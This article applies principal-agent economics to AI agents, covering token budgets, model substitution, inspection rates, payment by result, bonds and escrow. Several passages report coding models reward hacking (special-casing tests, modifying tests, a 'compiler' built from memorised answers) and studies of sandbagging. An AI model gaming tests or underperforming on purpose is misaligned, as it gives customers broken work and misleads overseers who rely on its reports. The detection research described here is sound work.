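# Detecting low effort and declining quality in work delegated to AI agents

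## What low effort means when an AI agent does the work

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands, and editing text or code. Software teams assign agents bug fixes, and law firms assign them due diligence. The customer mostly sees the finished work and a short report on it. The quality of the result depends on how long the model reasoned, how many files it opened, and whether it tested its changes. This work costs money, and the customer cannot easily tell when some of it has been skipped.

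Economists call this kind of arrangement a principal-agent relationship. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) defines it as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to the agent. The paper opens with Adam Smith's remark of 1776 that one cannot expect company directors to guard other people's money as anxiously as their own. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Asymmetric information* gives everyday examples, such as a tenant looking after a landlord's flat and a mechanic repairing a customer's car. The problem arises when an action benefits the principal but is a burden to the agent, and no contract can enforce it because only the agent knows about it or no court could verify it. The agent then has an incentive to do less, which is called moral hazard, a term from insurance.

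### One bug fix and the parties behind it

Take a firm whose invoicing software rounds sales tax wrongly. The firm passes the bug to a coding agent that it rents from a software company, and an hour later it receives a patch with a message that all tests pass. The firm is the principal, since it delegates the work and bears the loss if the patch fails in use. Effort means the costly inputs behind the patch: the size of the model, the tokens it spent on reasoning, the files it read, the tests it ran. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, and by which providers usually bill.)

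"Agent" is ambiguous here because up to four parties, including the model, may have determined how much effort went into the work. During the run, the model's outputs determine which files the program opens and when the work stops. But the model doesn't pay for tokens or keep the money saved by using fewer, so if it stops early, the reason lies in its training or its instructions.

The provider, the firm that runs the model and pays for its computation, has an ordinary profit motive. It could give the model less room to reason, or serve a cheaper or compressed model in place of the advertised one (model substitution). Its incentives depend on how it charges. Under a flat subscription, the provider saves money on every token it does not generate. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) point out in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* that per-token billing rewards padding an easy problem with needless reasoning,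 or covertly using a weaker model to save on costs.

Often another firm stands between provider and customer: a reseller, which buys access to the provider's model, wraps it in its own software and sells the package as a coding agent. If the reseller charges a fixed fee per fix and pays the provider per token, it gains from every test the agent skips. Sreenivas and Larson model roughly this position. The agent's side picks both a model and a token budget in secret, and the principal observes only the quality of the output, which follows the curve

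q = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where x is the number of tokens, M the model's ceiling and k the rate at which quality approaches it. The flattening of this curve makes cutting tempting. A budget that brings a model to 98% of its ceiling still brings it to about 86% after someone halves it. Half the computing bill disappears, and about one in eight of the fixes that would have worked now fails. A customer who looks at one fix at a time will probably not notice.

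The coding agent may also pass part of the job to another AI agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that small mismatches of intent spread down a chain of agents, because each one tends to carry out whatever its safety filters let through. The delegating agent is now a principal too, but it is hardly better informed than the firm. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives three reasons. What a sub-agent has read stays in its own context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take into account. Its trained parameters do not show how it will behave. And the delegating agent sees only part of its reasoning, or none. Some effort also benefits only the next agent in the chain. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned this situation into a game,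 in which several models paid for a check less often as its private cost rose.

### Causes of a bad patch

If an agent's patch is bad, a provider or reseller may have cut back on computation, the service may have had a fault, or the model may have taken a shortcut it learned in training or underperformed on purpose. These causes need different remedies, but they look much the same to the customer.

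Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the spring of 2026 had two of these causes at once. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4, after internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence on most tasks and much shorter waits. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent, but most stayed on the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The company had explained the change inside the product and given long delays as its reason, so this was not moral hazard in the strict sense. But the episode shows that whoever sells an agent can change its effort setting in the product layer without changing the model, and a less open seller could do so without telling users.

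On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users saw forgetfulness and odd choices of tool. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. It probably also made users' allowances run out faster, because the system had to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored. The work got worse while computing costs rose, the opposite of what a provider would want from reducing effort. Even with full access to its own systems, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and customers have far less information.

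Models can also learn shortcuts in training. Developers reward coding models when a set of tests passes, whether the model repaired the code or made the tests pass some other way. Tomašev and colleagues use the term reward hacking for exploiting loopholes in the reward to score well while defeating the designers' intent. In the invoicing example, the model might write special cases for the handful of invoices in the test file. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists related tricks, such as retrieving the original fix or modifying the tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that models usually begin with an honest attempt and turn to shortcuts once it stalls, mostly on the hardest problems. These shortcuts need not come from a wish to save money, and they may even use more tokens than admitting failure would.

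Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, in which a model suppresses an ability it has. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) mentions agents that act "lazy" to avoid a user's goal. Tomašev and colleagues note controlled experiments in which frontier models strategically underperformed on evaluations, but they think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. Sandbagging is therefore the least likely of the four explanations for low effort on an ordinary bug fix, though it would be the hardest for a customer to rule out.

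### Why inability looks the same

A model that cannot fix the bug will also return a bad patch, possibly with the same confident note, which makes inability hard to tell from low effort. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) encountered this difficulty in *SpecBench* and did not quite resolve it. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, each with two sets of tests. The agents could see the first set, which checked features one at a time. The second set was hidden and combined the same features, as real use would. Nearly all agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but weaker models had a larger gap between their visible and hidden scores.

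Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, which is clearly right in some cases. One agent, for example, produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs. But an honest attempt by a weak model will leave the same kind of gap if the model gets each feature to work but cannot make them work together. Weaker models have larger gaps, which is consistent with either explanation.

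To tell deliberate underperformance from inability, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied to language models a method psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing will get about 25% right, so someone who gets 5% right must know the answers in order to avoid them. But small models told to underperform drifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. The method is even harder to apply to a bug fix, which has no chance score to compare the result with. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test on a whole series of scores, which would at least suit a customer with records of many jobs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) expects that distinguishing deliberate underperformance from a failure to draw out what a model can do would be a significant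 challenge in a real audit.

The remedy depends on whether the agent is capable of better work. Rauba and colleagues separate moral hazard, where the principal cannot see what the agent does, from adverse selection, where the principal cannot see what type of agent it has hired. A penalty may persuade a capable agent's owner to spend more on computation, but if the model is incapable, the most a penalty can do is persuade the seller to turn the job down.

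### Agency cost and hidden action

Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of delegation, which they call the agency cost, into three parts. Monitoring is what the principal spends to control the agent's behavior, through budget limits and operating rules as well as observation. For the invoicing firm, it includes an engineer's time reading the patch and a rule that the agent must run the full test suite. Bonding is what the agent's side spends to guarantee the agent's conduct or to ensure the principal is compensated for harm, for example by putting up a deposit. Residual loss is the harm that remains after both, such as the wrong invoices that still go out.

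Perfect work is therefore the wrong target. If the firm spends $10 of an engineer's time on each patch to avoid an expected loss of $4, delegation becomes more expensive, even if the software looks better.

Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) gave the problem of hidden effort its standard mathematical form. The agent chooses how much effort to make, and the principal sees only the outcome, which also depends on chance. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman services a machine and the owner observes how long it runs before it breaks down. More effort makes a long run more likely, but the machine can still break down early after careful work or run for a long time after careless work. The best contract raises or lowers pay according to how strongly the outcome indicates high or low effort.

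Holmstrom then adds a component that the repairman does not control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the contract should pay the repairman more when the failure was outside the repairman's control. This illustrates the general result that an extra signal improves the contract if and only if it provides information about effort that the outcome alone does not. For the invoicing firm, a record of which tests the agent ran could be such a signal. The result assumes that the signal takes no money or effort to obtain, so it does not show that any given signal is worth obtaining.

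Two obstacles can prevent a contract from making the agent's side bear the whole loss. In Holmstrom's model, the obstacle is the agent's dislike of risk. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) assumes an agent indifferent to risk and identifies the obstacle as limited liability, which means the principal can withhold payment but cannot make the agent's side pay. The second obstacle looks more serious for an AI service that sells a bug fix for a few dollars but could break a customer's billing.

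### When cutting effort does not pay

Suppose the reseller can either do the job properly or cut effort and save s. The firm inspects a patch with probability p. An inspection rejects deficient work with probability d, the catch rate, and wrongly rejects sound work with probability f, the false alarm rate. Each rejection costs the reseller a penalty F.

A reseller that cuts effort saves s and expects to lose pdF. One that does the job properly saves nothing and still expects to lose pfF, because of false alarms. Cutting effort does not pay when the saving is no larger than the difference between these losses:

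s ≤ p(d − f)F.

*Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (Lando, 2004) derives the same condition for a driver who chooses whether to speed when the speed camera sometimes misreads. Deterrence depends only on the difference between d, the chance of a fine when speeding, and f, the chance of a fine when not speeding. A one-percentage-point rise in missed offences therefore weakens deterrence as much as a one-percentage-point rise in wrongful fines.

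Suppose a reseller saves $3 per patch by cutting effort, inspections have a catch rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, and the penalty is $20. Each inspection then costs a reseller that cut effort an average of $10 more than one that did not ((0.6 − 0.1) × $20). The firm must therefore inspect at least 30% of patches to offset the $3 saving. At that rate, a reseller that cuts effort expects to pay $3.60 per patch in penalties. An honest one expects to pay $0.60, which it will presumably add to its price.

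The firm can inspect less if it raises the penalty, F. It needs to inspect only 10% of patches when F is $60, and only 1% when F is $600. Holmstrom notes that if a check reveals effort exactly and the contract allows high penalties, an arbitrarily small chance of checking is enough. False alarms make this approach less attractive, because although the honest reseller's expected loss stays at $0.60, with F at $600 it becomes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $600 for sound work. Even if the firm inspects every patch, F must be at least $6, and any bond or other security must cover that amount. If a contract caps the reseller's loss at $5, no amount of inspection of this quality will deter low effort.

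When d equals f, the right-hand side is zero, and no penalty works at any inspection rate. A reviewer who rejects 60% of bad patches and 60% of good ones has d = f = 0.6. That reviewer catches as many bad patches as the one in the example, but the reseller faces the same expected fine whether or not it cuts effort, so it may as well keep the $3. A larger fine only makes the work less attractive to both honest and dishonest sellers. Dütting and colleagues state the general principle that no payment scheme can induce an action if some mix of the other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost. If d falls below f, penalties reward cutting effort.

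The condition is a best case in that it assumes low effort always produces deficient work and full effort never does. Suppose instead that half the patches are deficient when the reseller cuts effort, and one in ten when it does not. The deterrent effect of the gap between d and f then falls to 0.4 of its former value, so an inspection is worth $4 in deterrence and the firm must inspect 75% of patches. This correction matters most on the tempting, flat part of Sreenivas and Larson's curve.

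Lando adds that drivers can choose any speed and, when the measurement error is moderate, may slow down more than the law requires as a precaution. Token budgets are also adjustable, so false alarms might lead a seller to do needless extra testing rather than cut corners. Lando also distinguishes mistakes about what was done from mistakes about who did it. If the reseller pays for the provider's faults whether or not it did its own part properly, the payment gives it no reason to do that part properly, so a penalty has to fall on the party whose choice it is meant to change.

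The competing remedies for low effort act on different parts of the condition. Paying by result makes the fee serve as F, because the agent's side loses it if an inspection finds the work deficient. Supporters of bonds, which the agent's side deposits in advance, want to raise F above the fee. Continuous human review, in which a person checks every output or important step before it takes effect, sets p to 1 and relies on the reviewer's d and f. Automated monitoring of the work record, the log of an agent's steps, aims to lower the cost of a high p and to raise d by examining how the agent worked. Tests of which model did the work raise d for model substitution, which a single patch would rarely expose. Sceptics about penalties reply that a model doesn't keep s or pay F, so penalties can change how the firms around it behave without changing how the model works.

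## Paying by result and inspecting selectively

A customer who pays only for good work has much less need to see how the agent's side produced it. The invoicing firm wants the coding agent to read files and run tests only because these steps make a sound patch more likely. If the reseller's fee depends on the quality of the patch, the reseller loses money whenever it skips a step that mattered, and it usually knows better than the firm which steps matter. For example, it can skip the full test suite after correcting a misspelt label but run it twice after changing the tax rules. The firm could hardly anticipate such distinctions in a monitoring rule.

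### What payment per token rewards

Most current prices depend little on results. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) recorded the public prices of 75 AI products in September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere billed software developers per token. Of the 29 products from AI companies with public prices, 16 were subscriptions with a usage quota. A subscription gives the provider a reason to save on computation, while payment per token rewards wordy answers and the covert use of a cheaper model.

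The customer also has to trust the provider's token count, since the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that lets a provider overcharge substantially without arousing suspicion, and that costs less to run than it brings in. The paper proposes charging in proportion to the number of characters, so that the provider gains nothing by misreporting tokens. But the provider would still earn more by writing longer text.

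There is a practical argument for paying per token. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that agents' token use on coding tasks varies widely and is hard to predict, and that even a simple problem can use up a large budget. A seller that quotes a fixed price takes on that risk and will presumably charge for it.

In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to try to measure how much of the extra computation is waste. A language model played an employee who supervised a coding agent and decided when to accept its work. Some simulated employees were told to keep the agent going, and others to get a correct result with little computation. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports with tests that decide whether a fix works. The employees told to limit computation used 9,400 tokens per task, compared with 21,100 for the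 others, and their success rate was almost the same (48.2% against 48.8%). On the hardest bugs, their success rate was only 25.0%, against 39.8% for the others, because stopping early cut out useful revision as well as padding. The simulated employees were following instructions and received no pay, so the experiment compares the two ways of working but doesn't test whether a payment scheme would produce either.

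### How large a share to pay

Sreenivas and Larson analyze a reseller that receives a share of the value of its work. If q in their quality curve, q = M(1 − e^(−kx)), is the percentage of jobs done correctly, and a correct job is worth $1 to the customer, then each point of q is worth one cent per job. The reseller receives a share α of that value and pays c cents for each of the x tokens it uses, so its expected profit per job is αq − cx, and the customer keeps (1 − α)q.

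The reseller adds tokens until the next one costs as much as it earns. The first token earns the most, αMk, so the reseller does no work at all unless α is above the activation threshold,

τ = c/(Mk).

Above that threshold it spends (1/k) ln(α/τ) tokens, and quality reaches M(1 − τ/α). A higher share buys better work but leaves the customer with less of its value. With a single model available, the customer's gain, (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α), is largest at

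α* = √τ.

Suppose the model can get at most 80% of jobs right (M = 80), k is 0.001, and a token costs 0.0032 cents. Then τ is 0.04 and the best share is 0.2, or 20 cents for each correct job.

| Reseller's share | Tokens per job | Jobs done correctly | Customer keeps, per job | Reseller's profit, per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 916 | 48% | 43.2 cents | 1.9 cents |
| 20% | 1,609 | 64% | 51.2 cents | 7.6 cents |
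| 40% | 2,303 | 72% | 43.2 cents | 21.4 cents |
| 100% | 3,219 | 76.8% | 0 | 66.5 cents |

A reseller that kept the full value would spend 3,219 tokens and get 76.8% of jobs right, as would a customer who ran the model itself. At the share that suits the customer best, the reseller spends half as many tokens and gets 64% right. The formulas give this halving for any values of M, k and c. Even the customer's best contract of this kind therefore leaves some low effort, because the extra fees needed to gain the other 12.8 percentage points would exceed what those points are worth to the customer.

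In theory, the two sides could recover the loss if the reseller kept the whole dollar and paid the customer up to 66.5 cents in advance for the right to do the job. The reseller would then bear the full cost of its own shortcuts, but limited liability rules this arrangement out. A fixed fee from customer to reseller is wasted money in this model, since it changes neither the token budget nor the choice of AI model.

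When the better model has the higher activation threshold, the reseller runs the cheaper one until the reseller's share passes a switching point, then changes abruptly to the better one. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curve to six small open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on competition mathematics and a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. One pair consisted of two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2, with ceilings of 50% and 82% in mathematics. With the larger model costing four times as much per token, they put the switching point at a share of about 0.37. The square-root formula gives a best share of only 0.23 for the larger model, but the reseller would still run the smaller one at that share, so the customer has to pay well above the formula to get the larger model.

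The fitted curves follow the data closely, with one correction for some reasoning models, which needed about 1,000 tokens on the mathematics before any correct answers appeared. However, Sreenivas and Larson chose most of the prices so that a switching point would exist. Their calibration therefore supports the shape of the curve but does not show where real sellers switch.

They also tested whether the two sides could find these contracts by trial and error. A simple learning algorithm played the reseller for 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each, choosing a model and a token budget in response to a randomly drawn share. Its switching points were typically within 10–15% of the predictions (0.41 for the Llama pair). A second algorithm then played the customer against this trained reseller and settled near the predicted best share. Larger language models, prompted to maximise the reseller's profit,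 did less well. They moved to the better model as the share rose, but used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable. An AI system managing a reseller's budget might therefore cut effort further than would be best for the reseller.

Payments tailored to each outcome can earn a customer more than a contract that pays a plain share of the value. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, a plain share earns the customer at most 3, while tailored payments earn 3.5. But tailored payments depend on knowing exactly what the agent's side could do and what each option costs, and small errors can undermine them. When the customer knows only some of the available options, a share of the value gives the best guaranteed result under a broad range of assumptions. This is an advantage with AI services, since the reseller may adopt a model next month that the customer has never heard of.

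The analysis so far assumes that the customer can check the quality of every job for free. Sreenivas and Larson show that a fixed checking cost leaves the best share unchanged, but the contract is worth having only if a check costs less than the customer's gain, which is 51.2 cents in the example. For a job worth a dollar, that rules out almost any human review.

### A cheap signal before a costly check

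*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts in which the customer first looks at a cheap signal and pays for a closer check only after certain signals. The customer announces in advance which signals will lead to a check and what the provider will earn in each case, and the provider chooses a model knowing these rules.

The cheap signal has to carry some information. In one of the paper's examples, the good model costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, but only a check costing 1 can reveal whether the provider used it. The payment and the check use up the value, so the customer gains nothing by delegating.

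Their first study concerns question answering. The provider could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4o. The cheap signal was whether an answer had at least 250 characters, and the costly check was a person comparing the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, for $0.30. Saig and colleagues assumed that a winning answer was worth $2 to the customer. Under the best contract, the customer checks only short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. The customer pays $0.03 for each long answer without checking it.

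These terms are enough to make GPT-4o the provider's most profitable choice. Only about one in nine of its answers is short, so checking costs the customer about 3 cents per answer on average instead of 30. The customer keeps $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best non-adaptive contract. Without selective checks, the customer would do better with GPT-4o Mini. Because the provider's effort is hidden, the customer still pays about 5 cents per answer, on the study's figures, for computation that costs the provider about half a cent.

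The 14% is best read as an illustration, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and prices and quality gaps have changed since. When Saig and colleagues redrew the sample of questions at random, the adaptive contract was strictly better about 90% of the time, with gains between 1.5% and 21%.

The second study uses newer models and bug fixes from SWE-bench. GPT-5 resolved 65% of the bugs, while GPT-5 mini resolved 59.8% at about an eighth of the cost. A provider that quietly switched between them would save most of its bill and lose only about five fixes in a hundred, which a customer could hardly notice from a few examples. Saig and colleagues simulated a customer who sees 2 test results and can then pay for 8 more. The best policy changed as the price of the extra tests rose:

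- While they are cheap, the customer runs them after both first tests pass, to confirm the success before paying for it.
- At a higher price, the customer runs them only after both first tests fail, which gives the provider a second chance. With GPT-5 this happens about 12% of the time, whereas both tests pass about 42% of the time, so the customer buys far fewer tests.
- Beyond a certain price, the customer never runs them.

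When they also varied the number of tests, 3 initial and 17 further tests gave the lowest total cost at the price they assumed. The simulation treats the tests as independent. When the tests were correlated, the best policies were just as simple, but the contract cost more because a second test that mostly repeats the first adds little information. The best policies are easy to compute when the tests are independent or the provider has only a few models. Saig and colleagues prove that, in general, finding even a roughly optimal policy is computationally intractable.

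### Why random inspection has no best rate

The customer could also inspect at random, for example by checking 10% of the code modules that pass a first test. Saig and colleagues show that this version of the problem has no best contract, and they credit the economist James Mirrlees with a similar result for contracts without optional checks. Suppose the customer checks one job in ten and pays $5 whenever a check finds good work. A provider doing good work then expects 50 cents per job. Checking one job in a hundred and paying $50 gives the provider the same expected pay and cuts the inspection bill by 90%. The customer can always save more by checking less often and raising the reward, so no contract is the best one. In practice, no customer has the budget for ever-larger rewards, and a provider with even a slight dislike of risk would reject such a contract.

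An optimum exists again under either of two restrictions. The first is that the customer cannot commit to an inspection rate, so it checks a job only if the check is worth its cost at that moment. A rate between never and always is then believable only if the customer is indifferent between checking and not checking, so the fee it expects to save by checking must equal the cost of the check. The $500 reward fails this condition, because a customer who had promised it would prefer not to check.

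Under the second restriction, the payment after a check cannot exceed the payment without one. This suits code review, where a closer look tends to uncover faults that justify a lower fee. It also means that the seller can lose no more than its fee when checked, so the customer cannot make up for rare checks with very large penalties.

Saig and colleagues give a small numerical example of how much random checking saves under these restrictions. Checking one signal every time costs the customer 6.6 in total. If checks can only lower the fee, the best plan is to check that signal 62.5% of the time, at a total cost of 6.375. If the customer cannot commit to a rate, the figures are 52.5% and 6.315. The savings are only 3–4%, and both rates are far above an occasional spot check. They constructed this example to prove that savings are possible, so it is little guide to how large savings usually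 are.

### Customers who can leave

Many customers penalize a disappointing service simply by cancelling it. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that the freedom to cancel can stop payment by result from working. If the provider earns a fixed amount per success and the customer leaves after the first one, perhaps because they needed only one theorem proved, the provider will receive one payment whichever model it runs. It therefore wants to reach that success as cheaply as possible.

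On a public leaderboard of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run. The provider therefore prefers Sonnet, and raising the payment doesn't change this, because the provider would receive the same amount with either model. The customer loses little except time if they can recognise a failure at a glance, but considerably more if they have to test every attempt.

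The opposite scheme is to pay one large sum only if every task succeeds. For a contract of fixed length, this is the cheapest way to secure the better model. But it fails too if the contract runs until the customer leaves at the first failure, because the sum never falls due and the provider has no reason to pay for the better model.

Velasevic and colleagues propose paying the provider a fixed sum if, when the customer leaves, the whole record is at least as probable under the promised model as under the cheaper one. With the leaderboard's figures, each success multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the cheaper model by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28. The provider earns the sum if the product of these factors is at most 1, which requires a success rate of about 56% or more. The sum has to be larger if the better model costs more, or if the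 two models' records are harder to tell apart.

Even an honest provider using Opus fails the first task 39% of the time, and then gets nothing if the customer leaves at once. A more lenient threshold can limit this risk to any chosen level, but the customer has to promise a larger sum. Another version of the contract needs only the promised success rate, so the customer doesn't need to know how the cheaper model performs. In a test on the leaderboard data, a contract designed against one cheaper Claude model also deterred the provider from using any of the other Claude models listed.

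The threat of leaving also disciplines a seller through the loss of future fees. If a customer pays a flat fee per task and leaves at the first failure, a provider using Opus would keep this customer for 2.6 tasks on average, and one using Sonnet for 2.0. On the same leaderboard figures, the extra fees justify the cost of Opus only if the fee is at least about 3.5 times what Opus costs to run, so the threat does little to discipline a provider with thin margins.

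### What counts as a resolution

Gupta found payment by result only in customer service. Of 52 products from AI companies, only Sierra's was explicitly priced per outcome, and Sierra did not publish the rate. Gupta also sampled products chosen for their unusual pricing and found three more: Zendesk's AI agents, Salesforce's Agentforce and Intercom's Fin. Agentforce charges per conversation, which is a poor measure of whether anyone got help. Fin costs $0.99 per resolution, with a minimum of 50 resolutions a month. The trade publication SaaStr reports that Fin grew from $1 million to more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue on this model. Buyers evidently like the arrangement, but the growth is not evidence that the answers got better.

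Much depends on what counts as a resolution. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* describes a definition that counts a conversation as resolved when the user confirms satisfaction or accepts a suggested help article. In some channels, a conversation also counts as provisionally resolved after 72 hours without activity, and a separate AI model reviews the transcript before the resolution is recorded. But users may go silent because they got an answer or because they gave up in frustration. Follow-up calls could distinguish the two, but few people would respond. The fee then depends largely on how often the reviewing model catches unresolved cases, and an agent that wears users out could earn nearly as much as one that helps them.

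Software work is harder to price by result. The consultancy Bain expects this kind of pricing to remain narrow for several years, partly because companies struggle to measure software engineering productivity consistently. Customers also need enough leverage to ask for such terms. *Teaming Up with AI* describes one possible future in which a few providers dominate the market and only users with enough market power can negotiate payment by result.

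### Work that the measure leaves out

The most serious objection to payment by result is that the seller will work towards whatever the customer measures. Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks, strong rewards for the measurable part of the job draw effort away from the rest, so weaker rewards or even flat pay can be better for the principal. If the invoicing firm pays whenever its tests pass, the reseller earns nothing by spending tokens on readable code or on handling a kind of invoice that the tests don't cover.

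Saig and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could game a crude signal such as length, and their question-answering contract looks exposed to this. A provider could tell its cheapest model to keep every answer under 250 characters and collect $0.47 for each one that won the comparison. On the study's figures, it would earn more than an honest provider if only about one in ten of its answers won, while the customer paid $0.30 to check every answer. They consider unit tests much more robust because it is generally very hard to pass them without a correct program. This looks optimistic, at least when the agent can see the tests. In *SpecBench*, agents' near-perfect scores on visible tests often did not carry over to hidden ones.

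The best answer is probably to pay for something the reseller cannot target. If the firm chooses its second set of tests after the patch arrives, the reseller can improve its chances only by delivering code that works more generally. An adaptive contract allows this, because the costly check can differ in kind from the cheap signal. The firm could also lower the share it pays for passing tests, which gives the reseller less reason to target them but reduces effort overall. Neither change helps with a fault that appears long after payment, such as an error in a tax rule that applies once a year. For such faults, the firm needs some way to get money back.

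## Refunds, bonds, escrow and insurance

A full refund returns only the fee, however much the error costs to correct. Suppose the firm pays the reseller $8 for the coding agent's patch, which passes every test. Eleven months later, the patch mishandles a tax rule that applies only at year-end and produces a batch of wrong invoices. The refund is still $8, and the reseller could foresee that limit when it decided how much testing to buy. With a bond, the reseller deposits money in advance and risks losing more than its fee.

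The argument for making the agent's side pay for bad work is that it can prevent the loss most cheaply. The reseller chooses the model, sets the token budget and has records from thousands of jobs, while the firm sees one patch. A reseller that bears the loss will run another test whenever the test costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent. A bond also helps the firm choose between sellers. A reseller that expects to lose one deposit in a hundred can offer a bond cheaply, but one that expects to lose one in three must raise its price or turn the job down. If the work is bad anyway, the firm has money for repairs.

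### What a bond adds to the fee

In the earlier example, cutting effort saved $3, the catch rate was 0.6, the false alarm rate was 0.1 and the penalty was $20, so the firm had to inspect 30% of patches. If the reseller can lose only its $8 fee, each inspection provides (0.6 − 0.1) × $8 = $4 of deterrence, and the firm must inspect 75%. Adding a $30 bond raises the penalty to $38 and the deterrence per inspection to $19, so inspecting about 16% is enough.

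False alarms still cost an honest reseller 60 cents per patch in each case. The lowest inspection rate that deters is p = s/((d − f)F), so the penalty F cancels out of the expected loss:

pfF = fs/(d − f) = 0.1 × $3/0.5 = $0.60.

The table adds the firm's own cost, assuming that an inspection takes $10 of an engineer's time.

| Penalty | Patches inspected | Inspection cost per patch | Honest reseller's chance of a wrongful penalty | Its expected loss per patch |
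|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 (fee only) | 75% | $7.50 | 7.5% | $0.60 |
| $20 | 30% | $3.00 | 3% | $0.60 |
| $38 (fee and bond) | 16% | $1.58 | 1.6% | $0.60 |

The bond saves the firm almost $6 per patch in inspections. The firm has to pay 60 cents through the price, and only a more accurate inspection can reduce that amount. A small reseller may ask for more than 60 cents, because a rare loss of $38 is harder to absorb than a frequent loss of $8.

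The fee alone may not deter low effort if low effort only sometimes produces a bad patch. In the earlier variation, half of low-effort patches are deficient, as are one in ten full-effort patches. An inspection then rejects 35% of low-effort patches and 15% of full-effort ones. With only the $8 fee at stake, that 20-point difference raises a reseller's expected loss from low effort by $1.60 per inspected patch. This is less than the $3 it saves, even if the firm inspects every patch. With $38 at stake, the increase is $7.60, and inspecting about 40% of patches is enough. But an honest reseller then expects to lose $2.25 per patch, more than a quarter of its fee, partly through false alarms and partly through its own honest failures.

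### Escrow, collateral and underwriting in one transaction

The Agentic Risk Standard, published in April 2026, combines several of these protections. It separates the fee for a service from any money the service handles on the customer's behalf (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Trust*). The fee always goes into escrow, where a third party holds it until the work passes a check. The customer can buy cover for the other money from an underwriter, which takes on a defined risk in return for a premium. The underwriter may require the service to post collateral, which works like a bond.

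In their example, a user called Andy has an AI assistant arrange the exchange of 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars:

1. The assistant offers a fee of $0.50, and the exchange service asks for $2. Both sign an agreement that sets the fee at $2 and fixes the task, the deadline and the criteria for success.
2. The assistant places the $2 in escrow.
3. The service asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and requires $1 in collateral. Andy pays the premium, and the service deposits the collateral.
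4. The assistant approves the release of the $10, together with either Andy or the underwriter.
5. The service exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt.
6. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the job passes, the service receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If the job fails, Andy gets the fee back. If the policy also covers the failure, the service may forfeit its collateral, and the underwriter pays Andy's claim up to the policy limit.

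If Andy declines the premium or the service refuses to post collateral, the exchange can go ahead only if Andy accepts the full risk.

The last step depends entirely on the evaluator, and the standard lets the parties to each agreement decide who that is and how they judge the work. A bank receipt makes the evaluator's job easy, but no comparable document shows that a patch is sound. The underwriting also does little for the invoicing firm, because it covers money handed over before the result is known. Ordinary deliverables such as reports get only escrow. Hua, Peng and colleagues even put tax filing in this group, although they list penalties and audits among the consequences of a bad return. Under the current standard, the reseller would probably risk only its $8.

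They tested the underwriting in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, each with a fixed probability of failure, averaging 15% across the jobs. With accurate risk estimates and premiums equal to the expected loss, users bought cover for 45% of transactions. Their losses fell by 61%, not counting the premiums, but the underwriter ended 1,412 simulated dollars in debt. With doubled premiums, users bought cover for only 13% of transactions, and their losses fell by only 24%. An underwriter that overlooked every risk sold cheap cover for 82% of transactions and ended 67,483 simulated dollars in debt.

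When the researchers varied the premium, failures fell by 12–23%, because some services refused to post collateral and their deals did not go ahead. Services in the simulation could not respond to a deposit by working more carefully, and the evaluator always learned the true outcome. The results are therefore evidence about whether an underwriter can stay solvent, but not about whether collateral increases effort or how the scheme handles mistaken verdicts.

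### When a larger stake deters

A bond costs the reseller money even if nobody claims it, because the deposit could have earned a return elsewhere. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines when this cost cancels the bond's deterrent effect. In its model, a good reputation brings a seller more business. Each period, the seller can either serve its customers honestly for a fee or take part of the value they have entrusted to it and start again with a poor reputation. It must deposit a stake proportional to its business and forfeits the stake if it cheats.

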